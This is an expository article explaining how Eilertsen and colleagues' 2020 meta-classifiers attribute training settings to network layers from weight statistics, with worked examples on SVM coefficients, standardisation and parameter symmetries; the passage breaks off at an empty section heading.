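# Attributing training effects to network layers by reading linear classifier weights and layer statistics

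## Trained networks, their layers and the statistics that summarise them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its answers are and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Before training, someone chooses the data, the parameters' starting values, the adjustment rule and many other things. Each of these choices is a *setting*. Two networks of the same design trained under different settings end up with different parameters, and a reproducible difference is a *footprint* of the setting.

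Attributing a training effect to a layer means finding where in the network a training setting changed the parameters. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to do this from the parameters alone. They trained about 16,000 small image-recognition networks under varied settings, summarised each layer by a handful of statistics, and fitted a linear classifier to predict one setting, such as the dataset, from a network's statistics. A classifier that takes trained networks as its inputs is called a *meta-classifier*. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and decides by the sum of the products. If a statistic of the first layer gets a large coefficient, the natural reading is that the setting affected the first layer.

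In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) count the 2020 work among the early approaches in a field that treats trained networks as data, as other fields treat images or text. Public repositories now hold very large numbers of trained networks, whose parameters reflect the architecture and the course of the optimisation as well as the task.

### Layers, filters and biases

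A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list and hands it on. A fully connected layer computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b).$$

Here $x$ is the incoming list and $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each *unit* of the layer. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight in its row, adds up the products, and then adds its own constant, the *bias*. The layer then applies a nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ to each result. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

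A convolutional layer applies the same arithmetic to small patches of an image. Each of its rows of weights is a *filter*, a grid of perhaps five by five pixels that slides across the image and produces one number at each position. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives a large output wherever the image goes from dark to light, so it detects a vertical edge. For a colour image, the filter has three weights per pixel, so a five-by-five filter has 75 weights and a single bias.

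The most relevant networks here share one architecture, with three convolutional layers of 8, 16 and 32 filters followed by three fully connected layers, and each has 92,868 parameters. The first layer has 600 filter weights but only eight biases, so a 99th percentile of its biases is computed from just eight values.

### Optimisers and batch normalisation

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and its gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each parameter. An *optimiser* is the rule that turns this gradient into a step. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) describes the simplest rule. Each step estimates the gradient on all the data from a small random batch of training examples, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Eilertsen and colleagues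 used three refinements: momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, and RMSProp and Adam, which adjust each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradient.

All the networks in the 2020 collection also use *batch normalisation*, which is the invention of Ioffe and Szegedy. Their worry was that every layer has to keep adapting while the layers before it change. So they inserted a step that holds the mean and spread of each unit's values steady. Suppose a unit produces the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ on a batch of $m$ examples. The step computes

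$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} (x_i-\mu_B)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are parameters that the optimiser adjusts like any others; they let the network undo the normalisation if that helps. In a convolutional layer each filter has one $\gamma$ and one $\beta$, and the mean and variance run over all positions in the image as well as over the batch.

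After training, the output for one image should not depend on which other images are in the batch, so the network replaces $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ with a running mean and a running variance stored during training. Each layer therefore has four sets of numbers: scale, shift, running mean and running variance. The optimiser sets the scale and shift. The running mean and variance are averages of what passed through the layer, so they reflect the data more directly than a weight does.

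Batch normalisation cancels any bias added just before it, because it subtracts the batch mean. For example, if a unit has the values 1, 1, 3, 3 on a batch, the mean is 2, the variance is 1, and the normalised values are −1, −1, 1, 1. Adding a bias of 10 changes the values to 11, 11, 13, 13 and the mean to 12, but the normalised values stay the same. Ioffe and Szegedy conclude that the bias can be removed, since $\beta$ serves the same purpose. The networks of 2020 still have a bias in every layer. In all layers but the last, changing the bias and the running mean by the same amount therefore leaves the normalised values, and so the network's output, unchanged.

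### A collection of networks as a data set

Eilertsen and colleagues chose each network's settings at random: one of five image datasets, one of three optimisers, one of four activation functions, one of four initialisation schemes, a learning rate, a batch size and whether to distort the training images. They also chose the architecture at random for 13,000 networks. The remaining 3,000 share the architecture described above, and the layer-by-layer statistics apply to these because "the second layer" has to mean the same thing in every network.

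Drawing at random has a point beyond variety. If researchers had used Adam mostly on hard datasets, nobody could separate a footprint of Adam from a footprint of hard datasets. With independent draws, the other settings balance out on average, and a systematic difference between the Adam networks and the rest must come from the optimiser. (Eilertsen and colleagues later discard runs that failed to learn, which disturbs the balance somewhat, because some combinations of settings fail more often than others.)

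Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained nearly 120,000 networks of 4,970 parameters each on four image datasets, without batch normalisation. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, trained 1,200 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify images. They trained each of 100 architectures under the same twelve combinations of learning rate and amount of data, so each combination is equally represented.

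Unterthiner and colleagues took care to give each combination of settings a single random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as the exact starting values. They had examined an earlier collection by another group, which used three seeds per combination, and found that the gap between training and test performance had a variance of about $10^{-5}$ among networks that differ only in seed, against $10^{-3}$ among networks in general. This similarity matters for any test of a meta-classifier. If two networks that differ only in seed are split between the fitting set and the test set, a predictor can do well by matching one to the other, and its score is then a poor measure of how it would perform on new networks.

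### The eight statistics and the doubtful gradient

Eilertsen and colleagues first string out all the parameters of a network in one long line: layer by layer, filter after filter, then the biases, then the batch-normalisation values. For the layer statistics they treat each *parameter kind* in each layer separately. There are six kinds: filters or weight matrices, biases, and the four sets of batch-normalisation values. A *layer statistic* is one number computed over all $N$ parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ of one kind in one layer. The method uses eight:

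- the mean $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \theta_i$;
- the variance $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\theta_i-\mu)^2$, which measures spread;
- the skewness $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{\theta_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3$, which is positive when the long tail lies on the side of large values and negative when it lies on the other side;
- the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles, where the $p$-th percentile is the value with $p$ per cent of the parameters below it.

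They then take the same eight on what they write as $\nabla\theta$ and call weight gradients. Anyone who works with neural networks will read this as the gradient of the loss, the quantity the optimiser uses. It is almost certainly not that. The 2020 paper contains no definition, only the remark that the gradient of the filters relates to how strongly they extract edges. This makes sense if the gradient is a difference between neighbouring entries, because an edge filter is one whose weights jump from negative to positive. A later paper with the same first author confirms it. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, reuse the sixteen features of 2020 as a baseline and give the formula

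$$\nabla\theta_i = \theta_{i+1}-\theta_i.$$

So these are *neighbour differences*, and that is the better name for them.

The 2024 formula applies to the whole sequence of parameters. The layer-by-layer version presumably takes differences within one kind of parameter in one layer, but neither paper states this. The order of the 75 entries in a first-layer filter is also unclear, and it considerably affects what the statistic measures. If the entries run along a row of pixels, a large difference between neighbours means an edge. If the three colour weights of each pixel are adjacent instead, two in every three differences measure colour contrast. Two of the five datasets consist of grey images copied into all three colour channels, and in networks trained on those, the three colour weights at a pixel receive practically the same updates. The differences between these weights would therefore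 stay close to their initial values, whatever edges the filter had learned.

Eight statistics, computed on both the parameters and the neighbour differences, give 16 features for each kind of parameter in each layer. The layer-wise classifiers of 2020 use 480 features, which corresponds to five layers if each has six kinds of parameter. The published coefficient plots also show five layers, three convolutional and two fully connected, but the architecture has six. The missing one must be the output layer, the only layer without batch normalisation. The coefficients therefore cannot reveal any effect that a training setting has on that layer.

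Unterthiner and colleagues made the most direct comparison of layer statistics with raw parameters, though on a related task, predicting a network's test accuracy. They used nearly the same statistics (mean, variance, and the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, computed separately for filters and biases) and scored the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictor explains. On networks trained with grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, a predictor built from decision trees reached 0.914 with seven statistics over the whole network, 0.970 with all 4,970 raw parameters, and 0.984 with 56 layer statistics. An almost linear predictor reached 0.186, 0.662 and 0.727 on the same three inputs. Splitting the statistics by layer helped both predictors, especially the almost linear one. That predictor still stayed far behind the trees, so a good part of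 the information is in combinations of statistics that a weighted sum cannot express. These results may not hold for predicting training settings such as the optimiser or dataset, rather than accuracy.

### The statistics of a layer with eight weights

As an example, a layer has four units, A to D, and two inputs, so each unit has two weights. The example uses whole-number weights to keep the arithmetic easy, but real weights are mostly small fractions.

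A = (1, −2), B = (5, 2), C = (0, 1), D = (−1, 2)

Flattened into a list, the layer's weights are 1, −2, 5, 2, 0, 1, −1, 2. They sum to 8, so the mean is 1. The deviations from the mean are 0, −3, 4, 1, −1, 0, −2, 1. Their squares sum to 32, so the variance is 32/8 = 4. Their cubes sum to 30, and dividing by 8 for the average and by $2^3$ for the cube of the standard deviation gives a skewness of 0.47. It is positive because the single large weight, 5, stretches the right tail. Sorted, the weights are −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5. Under the usual convention of interpolating between neighbours, the median is 1 and the 99th percentile is 4.79. With so few weights, the outer percentiles are close to the minimum and maximum.

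The seven neighbour differences are −3, 7, −3, −2, 1, −2, 3. Swapping units B and C changes the line to 1, −2, 0, 1, 5, 2, −1, 2 and the differences to −3, 2, 1, 4, −3, −3, 3.

| Statistic | Weights, in either order | Neighbour differences, order A B C D | Neighbour differences, order A C B D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Variance | 4 | 12.12 | 8.12 |
| Skewness | 0.47 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
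| 1st percentile | −1.93 | −3 | −3 |
| 25th percentile | −0.25 | −2.5 | −3 |
| 50th percentile | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 75th percentile | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 99th percentile | 4.79 | 6.76 | 3.94 |

The mean of the neighbour differences stayed the same after the swap only because A stayed first and D stayed last. When the differences are added, the intermediate terms cancel, so their mean is always $(\theta_N-\theta_1)/(N-1)$. It is close to useless as a summary because it depends on only the first and last parameters in the layer.

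### Changes that leave the network's function alone

Swapping B and C does nothing to the network as a function, provided the next layer swaps the weights it applies to them. With inputs (1, 1), no biases and ReLU, the four units output 0, 7, 1 and 1. If a unit in the next layer weights them by 2, 1, −1 and 3, it receives 0 + 7 − 1 + 3 = 9. After the swap it receives 0 − 1 + 7 + 3, which is also 9. The general formula, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) has it, is a sum over units,

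$$\sum_{j} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j),$$

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Kozyra and Bronstein add the rules for the rest of a modern network. The bias and all four batch-normalisation values must move with their unit or filter. The entries inside one filter must stay put, because a filter with shuffled pixels is a different filter.

The eight filters in the first layer can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, so that layer alone gives each network that many equivalent versions. The random starting values determine which version training produces. Comparing the third filter in one network with the third filter in another is therefore arbitrary. The mean, variance, skewness and percentiles of the parameters do not depend on the order of the filters, which is the main reason for using them.

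The order of the filters affects neighbour differences more for biases than for filter weights. Of the 599 differences among the first layer's filter weights, only seven compare weights from two filters, if the filters are stored one after another as the 2020 paper describes. Reordering the filters changes only those seven. Each filter has only one bias, so every difference between neighbouring biases compares two filters. Averaged over all possible orders, the squared neighbour difference of a set of $N$ biases is $2\sigma^2 N/(N-1)$, roughly twice their variance $\sigma^2$. So for biases, the extra eight features mostly repeat, with added noise, what the first eight contain about the spread. The same is true of the batch-normalisation values.

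The price of ignoring order is that the statistics also miss reorderings that matter. Turn unit B from (5, 2) into (2, 5) and it depends mainly on the second input instead of the first, which is a different function, while all eight statistics of the weights stay the same. A mirrored filter finds edges from light to dark instead of dark to light and has the same percentiles. (A sorted list of all the weights would be a finer summary than five percentiles, but it has this blind spot too.)

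Some changes to a network's parameters alter its layer statistics without changing the function it computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the case of batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of multiplying the weights before it by any positive number. If the factor is 10, the layer's percentiles grow tenfold and its variance a hundredfold. The network still gives the same answers, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, provided the running mean and variance are rescaled to match. Kozyra and Bronstein note that in ReLU networks without normalisation, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also preserves the function, although the weights become larger in one layer and smaller in the next. A change in the statistics therefore shows that the parameters changed, but showing that the network behaves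 differently as a result requires separate evidence.

### From a large coefficient to an affected layer

Written out in full, the reasoning from the classifier to the layer has four premises:

1. A setting changes some layer statistics.
2. A linear classifier recovers the setting on networks that played no part in fitting it.
3. Its large coefficients mark the statistics that changed.
4. The layer those statistics come from is where the setting had its effect.

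Eilertsen and colleagues do not present the argument in this form. They explain the coefficients only as an indication of which features were most important for separating the classes. But they conclude that a majority of the differences the optimiser causes are in the biases of the convolutional layers, and they trace the dataset to the filters of the first convolutional layer. These conclusions are about networks, so they depend on all four premises.

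The first two premises are empirical claims. Random draws of the settings allow a test of the first, and accuracy on new networks without near-twins tests the second. Accuracy cannot establish the third. Suppose one optimiser tends to produce larger weights before batch normalisation. Then the variance of the weights, their outer percentiles and the running variance all go up. Any one of these might be enough to identify the optimiser, so a classifier that uses only the running variance could be just as accurate as one that spreads its coefficients over all of them, even though every one of the statistics changed. The fourth premise is weak for a different reason. A setting affects the entire training run, and a change in an early layer alters the inputs of every later one, so the layer with the most informative statistics may only reflect a change that began in another layer.

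## What the normal vector of a one-versus-rest classifier says

To tell whether a large coefficient marks a statistic that a setting changed, we need to know what a coefficient measures. Two layer statistics are enough to work this out. Each network is then a point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ on a plane, and a collection of networks is a cloud of points. The same formulas hold in the 480-dimensional space formed by the 480 statistics of the 2020 study.

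### The boundary and the vector perpendicular to it

For two classes, a linear classifier adds a constant to its weighted sum of the statistics to get a score,

$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b,$$

and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The vector $w$ holds the coefficients. The constant $b$ shifts all scores equally and has nothing to do with the biases inside the networks. The boundary between the classes consists of the points with score zero, which form a line here and a *hyperplane* in more dimensions.

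The vector $w$ is called the *normal vector* because it is perpendicular, or "normal", to this boundary. If $p$ and $q$ are two points on the boundary, then $w\cdot p + b = 0$ and $w\cdot q + b = 0$, and subtracting one equation from the other gives $w\cdot(p-q) = 0$. The difference $p-q$ runs along the boundary, and a dot product of zero means that $w$ is at a right angle to it. For example, if $w = (1/3, 1)$ and $b = -1/3$, the points (1, 0) and (−2, 1) both score zero. Their difference is (3, −1), and its dot product with $w$ is 1/3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.

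The shortest way from a point $x$ to the boundary therefore runs along $w$. Let $\|w\| = \sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$ be the length of $w$. If the score of $x$ is positive, a step of length $d$ against $w$ leads to $x - d\,w/\|w\|$ and lowers the score by $d\|w\|$. The score reaches zero at $d = s(x)/\|w\|$. Negative scores work the same way in the other direction, so the distance is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

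In the example, the point (1, 1) has score 1 and $\|w\|$ is 1.05, so it lies 0.95 from the boundary.

Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten multiplies every score by ten but doesn't change the boundary or the distances to it. The boundary therefore determines the direction of $w$ but not its length, which depends on the fitting procedure. If the boundary is a vertical line, $w$ is horizontal, so $w_2$ is zero and the score doesn't depend on $x_2$. The more the line tilts away from vertical, the larger the share of $x_2$ in the score. This is what Eilertsen and colleagues mean when they write that the vector points along the feature axes most useful for separating the classes.

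### How a support vector machine sets the coefficients

If two clouds of points do not overlap, many lines separate them. A support vector machine, the classifier in the 2020 study, picks the line with the widest empty strip, or *margin*, around it. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) derives this rule from the distance formula. Every example of one class must score at least 1, and every example of the other at most −1. The nearest examples on each side then score exactly 1 and −1, and each lies $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary. The margin is therefore $2/\|w\|$ wide, so the shortest $w$ gives the widest margin.

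Real classes usually overlap, and then no line meets the requirement. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, solved this with a *soft margin*, which lets each example fall short at a price. In the form now usual, with labels $y_i = +1$ or $-1$ for the $n$ networks, the machine solves

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

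$\xi_i$ is the shortfall of network $i$. It is zero if the network lies on the correct side and outside the margin, and above 1 if the classifier misclassifies it. Whoever fits the classifier chooses $C$, which sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized.

The penalty term $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ pulls all coefficients towards zero. Because it squares them, it also favours spreading weight over several statistics. One coefficient of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, while two coefficients of 0.5 add 0.25 together, so two identical statistics get half the coefficient each.

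The effect of the penalty on size is easiest to calculate with a single statistic and one network per class, each at a distance $h$ from their midpoint. As long as both networks fall short, the machine minimises $\tfrac12 w^2 + 2C(1-wh)$, which gives $w = 2Ch$. Once $wh$ reaches 1 there is no shortfall left to remove, and $w$ stops growing. So

$$w = \min\left(2Ch,\ \frac1h\right).$$

The coefficient grows with the gap between the classes if $C$ is small, but shrinks as the gap grows if $C$ is large. This is because, with a wide gap, a small coefficient is enough to push the scores to 1 and −1. The size of a coefficient therefore doesn't measure how much a setting changed a statistic.

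The normal vector $w$ reflects the networks that are hardest to tell apart, not the typical network of a class. Burges points out that the examples at the margin, the support vectors, determine the boundary by themselves, so training without the others would give the same boundary. With a soft margin, examples that fall short of the margin also help determine the boundary.

### Three optimisers and three boundaries

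A support vector machine separates two classes, but the 2020 study has three, one per optimiser. *One-versus-rest* fits one machine per class to separate that class from all the other networks. A new network is assigned to the class whose machine gives it the highest score.

Suppose $x_1$ is the 99th percentile of the first layer's biases and $x_2$ the variance of the second layer's filter weights, both in convenient units and measured from their averages, so that they can be negative. There are only three networks to learn from (all numbers in this example are invented). The one trained with momentum lies at (−2, 0), the Adam network at (1, 1) and the RMSProp network at (1, −1). With a large $C$, the three machines have these coefficients:

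| Machine | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ | Constant $b$ | Score of a new network at (0.7, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum against the rest | −2/3 | 0 | −1/3 | −0.8 |
| Adam against the rest | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | 0.3 |
| RMSProp against the rest | 1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | −0.5 |

Each machine gives its own network a score of 1 and the other two −1. For the new network, the Adam machine computes 0.7/3 + 0.4 − 1/3 = 0.3, the highest of the three scores, so the guess is Adam. The highest score can be negative. A network at (0.2, 0.1) scores −0.47, −0.17 and −0.37, so the guess is still Adam.

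Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, argue from experiments and a literature review that one-versus-rest is as accurate as any of the more elaborate schemes, provided the two-class machines are well tuned. But the choice of scheme does change the coefficients. The main alternative fits one machine for each pair of classes. According to *Support Vector Machines*, a chapter in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, one of the library's standard routines always fits pairs internally, even when the user requests one-versus-rest scores. With five datasets, the difference is obvious because fitting pairs gives ten rows of coefficients instead of five. With three optimisers, both schemes give three rows, so a user can easily mistake one for the other.

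### One number per statistic

Three machines give each statistic three coefficients. Eilertsen and colleagues combine them by taking their norm over the classes. If $w_{c,j}$ is the coefficient of statistic $j$ in the machine for class $c$, the *coefficient norm*, in its usual Euclidean form, is

$$\|w_{\cdot,j}\| = \sqrt{\sum_c w_{c,j}^2}.$$

For $x_1$ this is $\sqrt{4/9+1/9+1/9} = 0.82$, and for $x_2$ it is $\sqrt{0+1+1} = 1.41$. By this score, the filter variance matters more for recognising the optimiser than the bias percentile. (Machines for pairs of optimisers would give 0.85 and 1.04, a much smaller lead.)

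The norm loses the signs of the coefficients because it squares them. The coefficients of $x_2$ show that a high variance is evidence for Adam and a low one for RMSProp, but the norm would still be 1.41 if the two optimisers' coefficients were swapped. The norm also doesn't show which classes a statistic separates. $x_2$ separates Adam from RMSProp and contributes nothing to the momentum classifier. A statistic with the coefficients 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58 would also have a norm of 1.41, although it would separate momentum from the other two. A researcher who wants to know what an optimiser does to a layer needs the individual coefficients, because "this layer differs between Adam and RMSProp" and "this layer differs between momentum and the rest" call for different explanations.

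The norm also tends to be larger for features that separate classes lying close together. Momentum lies 3 units from the other two optimisers along $x_1$, while Adam and RMSProp lie only 2 units apart along $x_2$, yet $x_2$ has the larger norm. This happens because the margin is $2/\|w\|$. The momentum classifier has a margin of 3 and a $w$ of length 0.67, and the Adam classifier has a margin of 1.90 and a $w$ of length 1.05. Classes that are separable but close together produce long vectors, which dominate the sum. If the classes overlap heavily, the effect can reverse, because the soft margin permits shortfalls and so allows a shorter $w$.

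### What one coefficient means

The coefficient $w_j$ measures only the change in score per unit of statistic $j$ with all the other statistics held fixed, so increasing that statistic by $\delta$ changes the score by exactly $w_j\delta$.

The last condition is easy to overlook. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* uses a 1985 American survey of the wages, schooling, age and work experience of 534 people. A linear model of the logarithm of the wage gives age a coefficient of −0.031, although the older people in the survey earn more on average. The coefficient is the change in predicted log wage for one more year of age *with schooling and experience unchanged*. That hardly ever happens in this survey, because someone a year older almost always has a year more of schooling or experience. Averaged over all 534 people, age is almost exactly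 schooling plus experience plus six, and the sum is exact for the first five people listed.

Layer statistics depend on each other in the same way. If the largest weight in the eight-weight example of the previous section rises from 5 to 6, the mean rises from 1 to 1.13, the variance from 4 to 5.11 and the 99th percentile from 4.79 to 5.72. Training changes weights, and each weight affects several statistics at once, so a coefficient often describes a change that no training run could produce.

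### Units, standardisation and the penalty

The same definition makes coefficients depend on units. If a statistic is written in units a thousand times smaller, its values become a thousand times larger, so its coefficient must become a thousand times smaller to keep the scores unchanged. In the wage formula, the largest coefficient by size is −0.117, for not being a union member, compared with 0.035 for a year of experience. But union membership is a yes-or-no feature with a standard deviation of about 0.4, while experience has a standard deviation of 12.4 years. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, as scikit-learn recommends, gives about −0.04 for not being a union member and 0.43 for experience.

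Layer statistics have different units. A percentile has the units of the weights, a variance has those units squared, and skewness has none. Suppose the variance of one layer's biases is 0.00008 in networks of one class and 0.00012 in networks of the other, while the 99th percentile of another layer's biases is 0.08 and 0.12. Both statistics separate the classes perfectly and differ between them by the same proportion. For either statistic alone to give scores of 1 and −1, its coefficient must be 1 divided by half the difference between the classes, which is 1/0.00002 = 50,000 for the variance and 1/0.02 = 50 for the percentile. Comparing these coefficients directly would make the variance seem a thousand times as important.

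With both statistics in one machine, the ranking flips. The half-gaps between the classes form the vector $h = (0.00002,\ 0.02)$, and the shortest $w$ that reaches the scores 1 and −1 is

$$w = \frac{h}{\|h\|^2} \approx (0.05,\ 50).$$

Now the percentile has a coefficient a thousand times larger. Raising its coefficient by 1 moves the scores by 0.02, while the same increase for the variance moves them by 0.00002, and the penalty is the same for both. The machine therefore puts nearly all the weight on the percentile. If the variances are expressed in hundred-thousandths, as 8 and 12, $h$ becomes (2, 0.02) and $w$ about (0.5, 0.005). The variance again has the larger coefficient, by a factor of a hundred, although the networks have not changed.

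*Standardisation* removes this arbitrariness. It replaces each statistic by

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - m_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the statistic over the networks used for fitting. (New networks get the same $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$, not their own.) Both statistics in the example become −1 for one class and 1 for the other, and both coefficients become 0.5. The manual chapter of scikit-learn highly recommends some such scaling because support vector machines "are not scale invariant". It also changes the verdict on the three optimisers. There the standard deviations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.41 and 0.82, and after standardisation both coefficient norms are 1.15, so the lead of the filter variance was entirely a matter of units.

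Multiplying the weights by the standard deviations after fitting does not always replace standardizing the features beforehand. It works for the wage formula, where the penalty is close to zero. In the variance and percentile example, it turns (0.05, 50) into (0.000001, 1), which still makes the variance look worthless, because the penalty had already shrunk its weight during fitting.

Even a standardised coefficient depends on the collection, because the standard deviation includes the spread from every setting that varied. In the 2020 collection, one initialisation scheme draws filter weights with a standard deviation of 1 and another sets them all to 0.1, while biases always start at zero. A filter statistic may therefore have a large standard deviation that comes mainly from the initialisation. A given change by the optimiser is then a small fraction of that standard deviation, but the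 same change in a bias statistic can be a much larger fraction of the bias statistic's standard deviation.

Eilertsen and colleagues mention neither standardisation nor the value of $C$ in the paper or its supplement, so their published coefficient norms could be in raw or standardised units. They report that logistic regression, another linear classifier, did no better than random guessing on their features. Two linear methods seldom differ that much on the same data, and badly scaled inputs are one possible cause. If the features were unscaled, percentiles may be prominent in the results partly because their values are larger than the variances of small parameters. Refitting the support vector machines on standardised statistics would settle the question, and this is possible because the group released both the networks and the scripts.

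### Whole networks as data points

This method differs from a *linear probe*, although both are linear classifiers whose coefficients people read. To fit a probe, a researcher feeds many inputs to one trained network, records a layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) for each one, and trains a classifier to predict a property of the *input* from those activations, such as whether a picture shows a cat. Each data point is one input, and each coefficient belongs to one unit of the layer.

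The 2020 method treats each whole network as a data point, labels it with a property of its training, and doesn't require running any images through it. The 2024 follow-up by Eilertsen and colleagues does the same with a collection of 13,000 networks, describing each by 1,024 numbers. A successful meta-classifier shows only that networks trained in different ways differ in their parameters, whereas a successful probe shows that a layer's activations carry information about the input. Each data point for a meta-classifier also takes far more compute to produce, since it requires a training run.

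Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe classifiers that predict from a brain scan which picture a person saw. They warn that a brain area that carries no information about the picture can still get a large coefficient if it helps to cancel noise. The warning is about linear classifiers in general, so it also applies to classifiers trained on layer statistics.

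### Squared coefficients as a ranking, from genes to layers

Ranking features by the squared coefficients of a support vector machine goes back to cancer research. In *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) wanted a short list of genes that distinguishes two types of leukaemia. They had measurements of 7,129 genes from only 38 patients for fitting and 34 for testing. They reasoned that the inputs with the largest coefficients influence the decision most, so if the classifier performs well, these inputs are the most informative.

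The square comes from asking how much the fitting objective $J$ would change if feature $i$ lost its coefficient. To second order, the change is

$$\Delta J_i \approx \frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial w_i^2}\,w_i^2,$$

and for $J = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$ the second derivative is 1, which leaves $\tfrac12 w_i^2$. Guyon and colleagues took this step from a 1990 method for pruning neural networks. It is looser for a support vector machine than it looks. The formula leaves out the first-order term, which is zero at an unconstrained minimum, but the machine's minimum is subject to constraints. Setting a coefficient to zero makes $\|w\|$ smaller, and the damage appears in the examples that then fall inside the margin. So $w_i^2$ is a sensible guide to a feature's importance for the fitted machine, not its exact cost.

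They also explain that a squared coefficient estimates the effect of removing one feature and becomes a poor guide when many are removed. Their procedure, *recursive feature elimination*, therefore refits the machine as it removes genes. After standardising every gene, they fit the machine, drop the genes with the smallest squared coefficients, and repeat with the remaining ones. With the last eight genes, the machine classified all 34 test patients correctly. It got 29 right with all 7,129 genes, and 31 with eight genes picked for how well each separates the classes on its own. The test set is small, and based on error rates they were 84 per cent confident that their genes are better.

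These results support using the ranking to find a good *set* of features much more strongly than they support using it to identify features that matter individually. Guyon and colleagues say that the top-ranked genes are not necessarily the most relevant individually. At sixteen genes or fewer, their list and the list of individually good genes shared at most a quarter of their entries, though both predicted well.

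The 2020 coefficient norm extends their criterion to several classes, since its square is the sum of the squared coefficients over the one-versus-rest classifiers. But Eilertsen and colleagues compute it from a single fit on all the statistics, without eliminating any and refitting. They use it to locate an effect in a network rather than to choose inputs for a predictor.

A second experiment in the gene study shows how much these two uses can differ. Guyon and colleagues fitted a classifier on 31 samples to tell colon tumours from normal tissue, and the top-ranked gene was one for smooth muscle. The normal samples contained more muscle than the tumours, so the gene predicted tissue type well but presumably had nothing to do with cancer. When they used all 62 samples, the gene fell to 41st place.

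## The 2020 experiment on 16,000 small image networks

Eilertsen and colleagues could guard against accidents like the muscle gene because they trained every network themselves and drew its settings at random from a fixed menu:

| Setting | Options | Accuracy of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 20% |
| Optimiser | Adam, RMSProp, momentum | 33% |
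| Activation function | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | 25% |
| Initialisation | constant, random normal, Glorot uniform, Glorot normal | 25% |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 25% |
| Distorted training images | no, yes | 50% |
| Filter size in pixels | 3, 5, 7 | 33% |
| Number of convolutional layers | 3, 4, 5 | 33% |
| Number of fully connected layers | 3, 4, 5 | 33% |
| Width of the last convolutional layer | 16, 32, 48 | 33% |
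| Width of the first fully connected layer | 64, 128, 192 | 33% |

They also drew a learning rate between 0.0002 and 0.005, which fell by 4 per cent after every *epoch* (one pass through the training images). The 3,000 networks that share an architecture differ only in the learning rate and the first six settings in the table.

MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST images of clothes, SVHN photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Each dataset has ten classes, and all images are 32 by 32 pixels after rescaling. ELU is a smoother variant of ReLU, while sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh to between −1 and 1. The two Glorot schemes draw random starting weights, with a smaller spread for layers that have more connections.

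The constant scheme is impractical because all filters in a convolutional layer start out equal and receive equal updates, so in exact arithmetic the layer never becomes more than one filter repeated. Many runs with this scheme failed, especially those with sigmoid. Eilertsen and colleagues fitted test accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a weighted sum of the settings, using only networks that had learned something. In this fit, random normal initialisation was about 1.3 standard deviations below the Glorot schemes, momentum was about 0.6 below Adam, and batch size made almost no difference.

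### Stopping rules and failed runs

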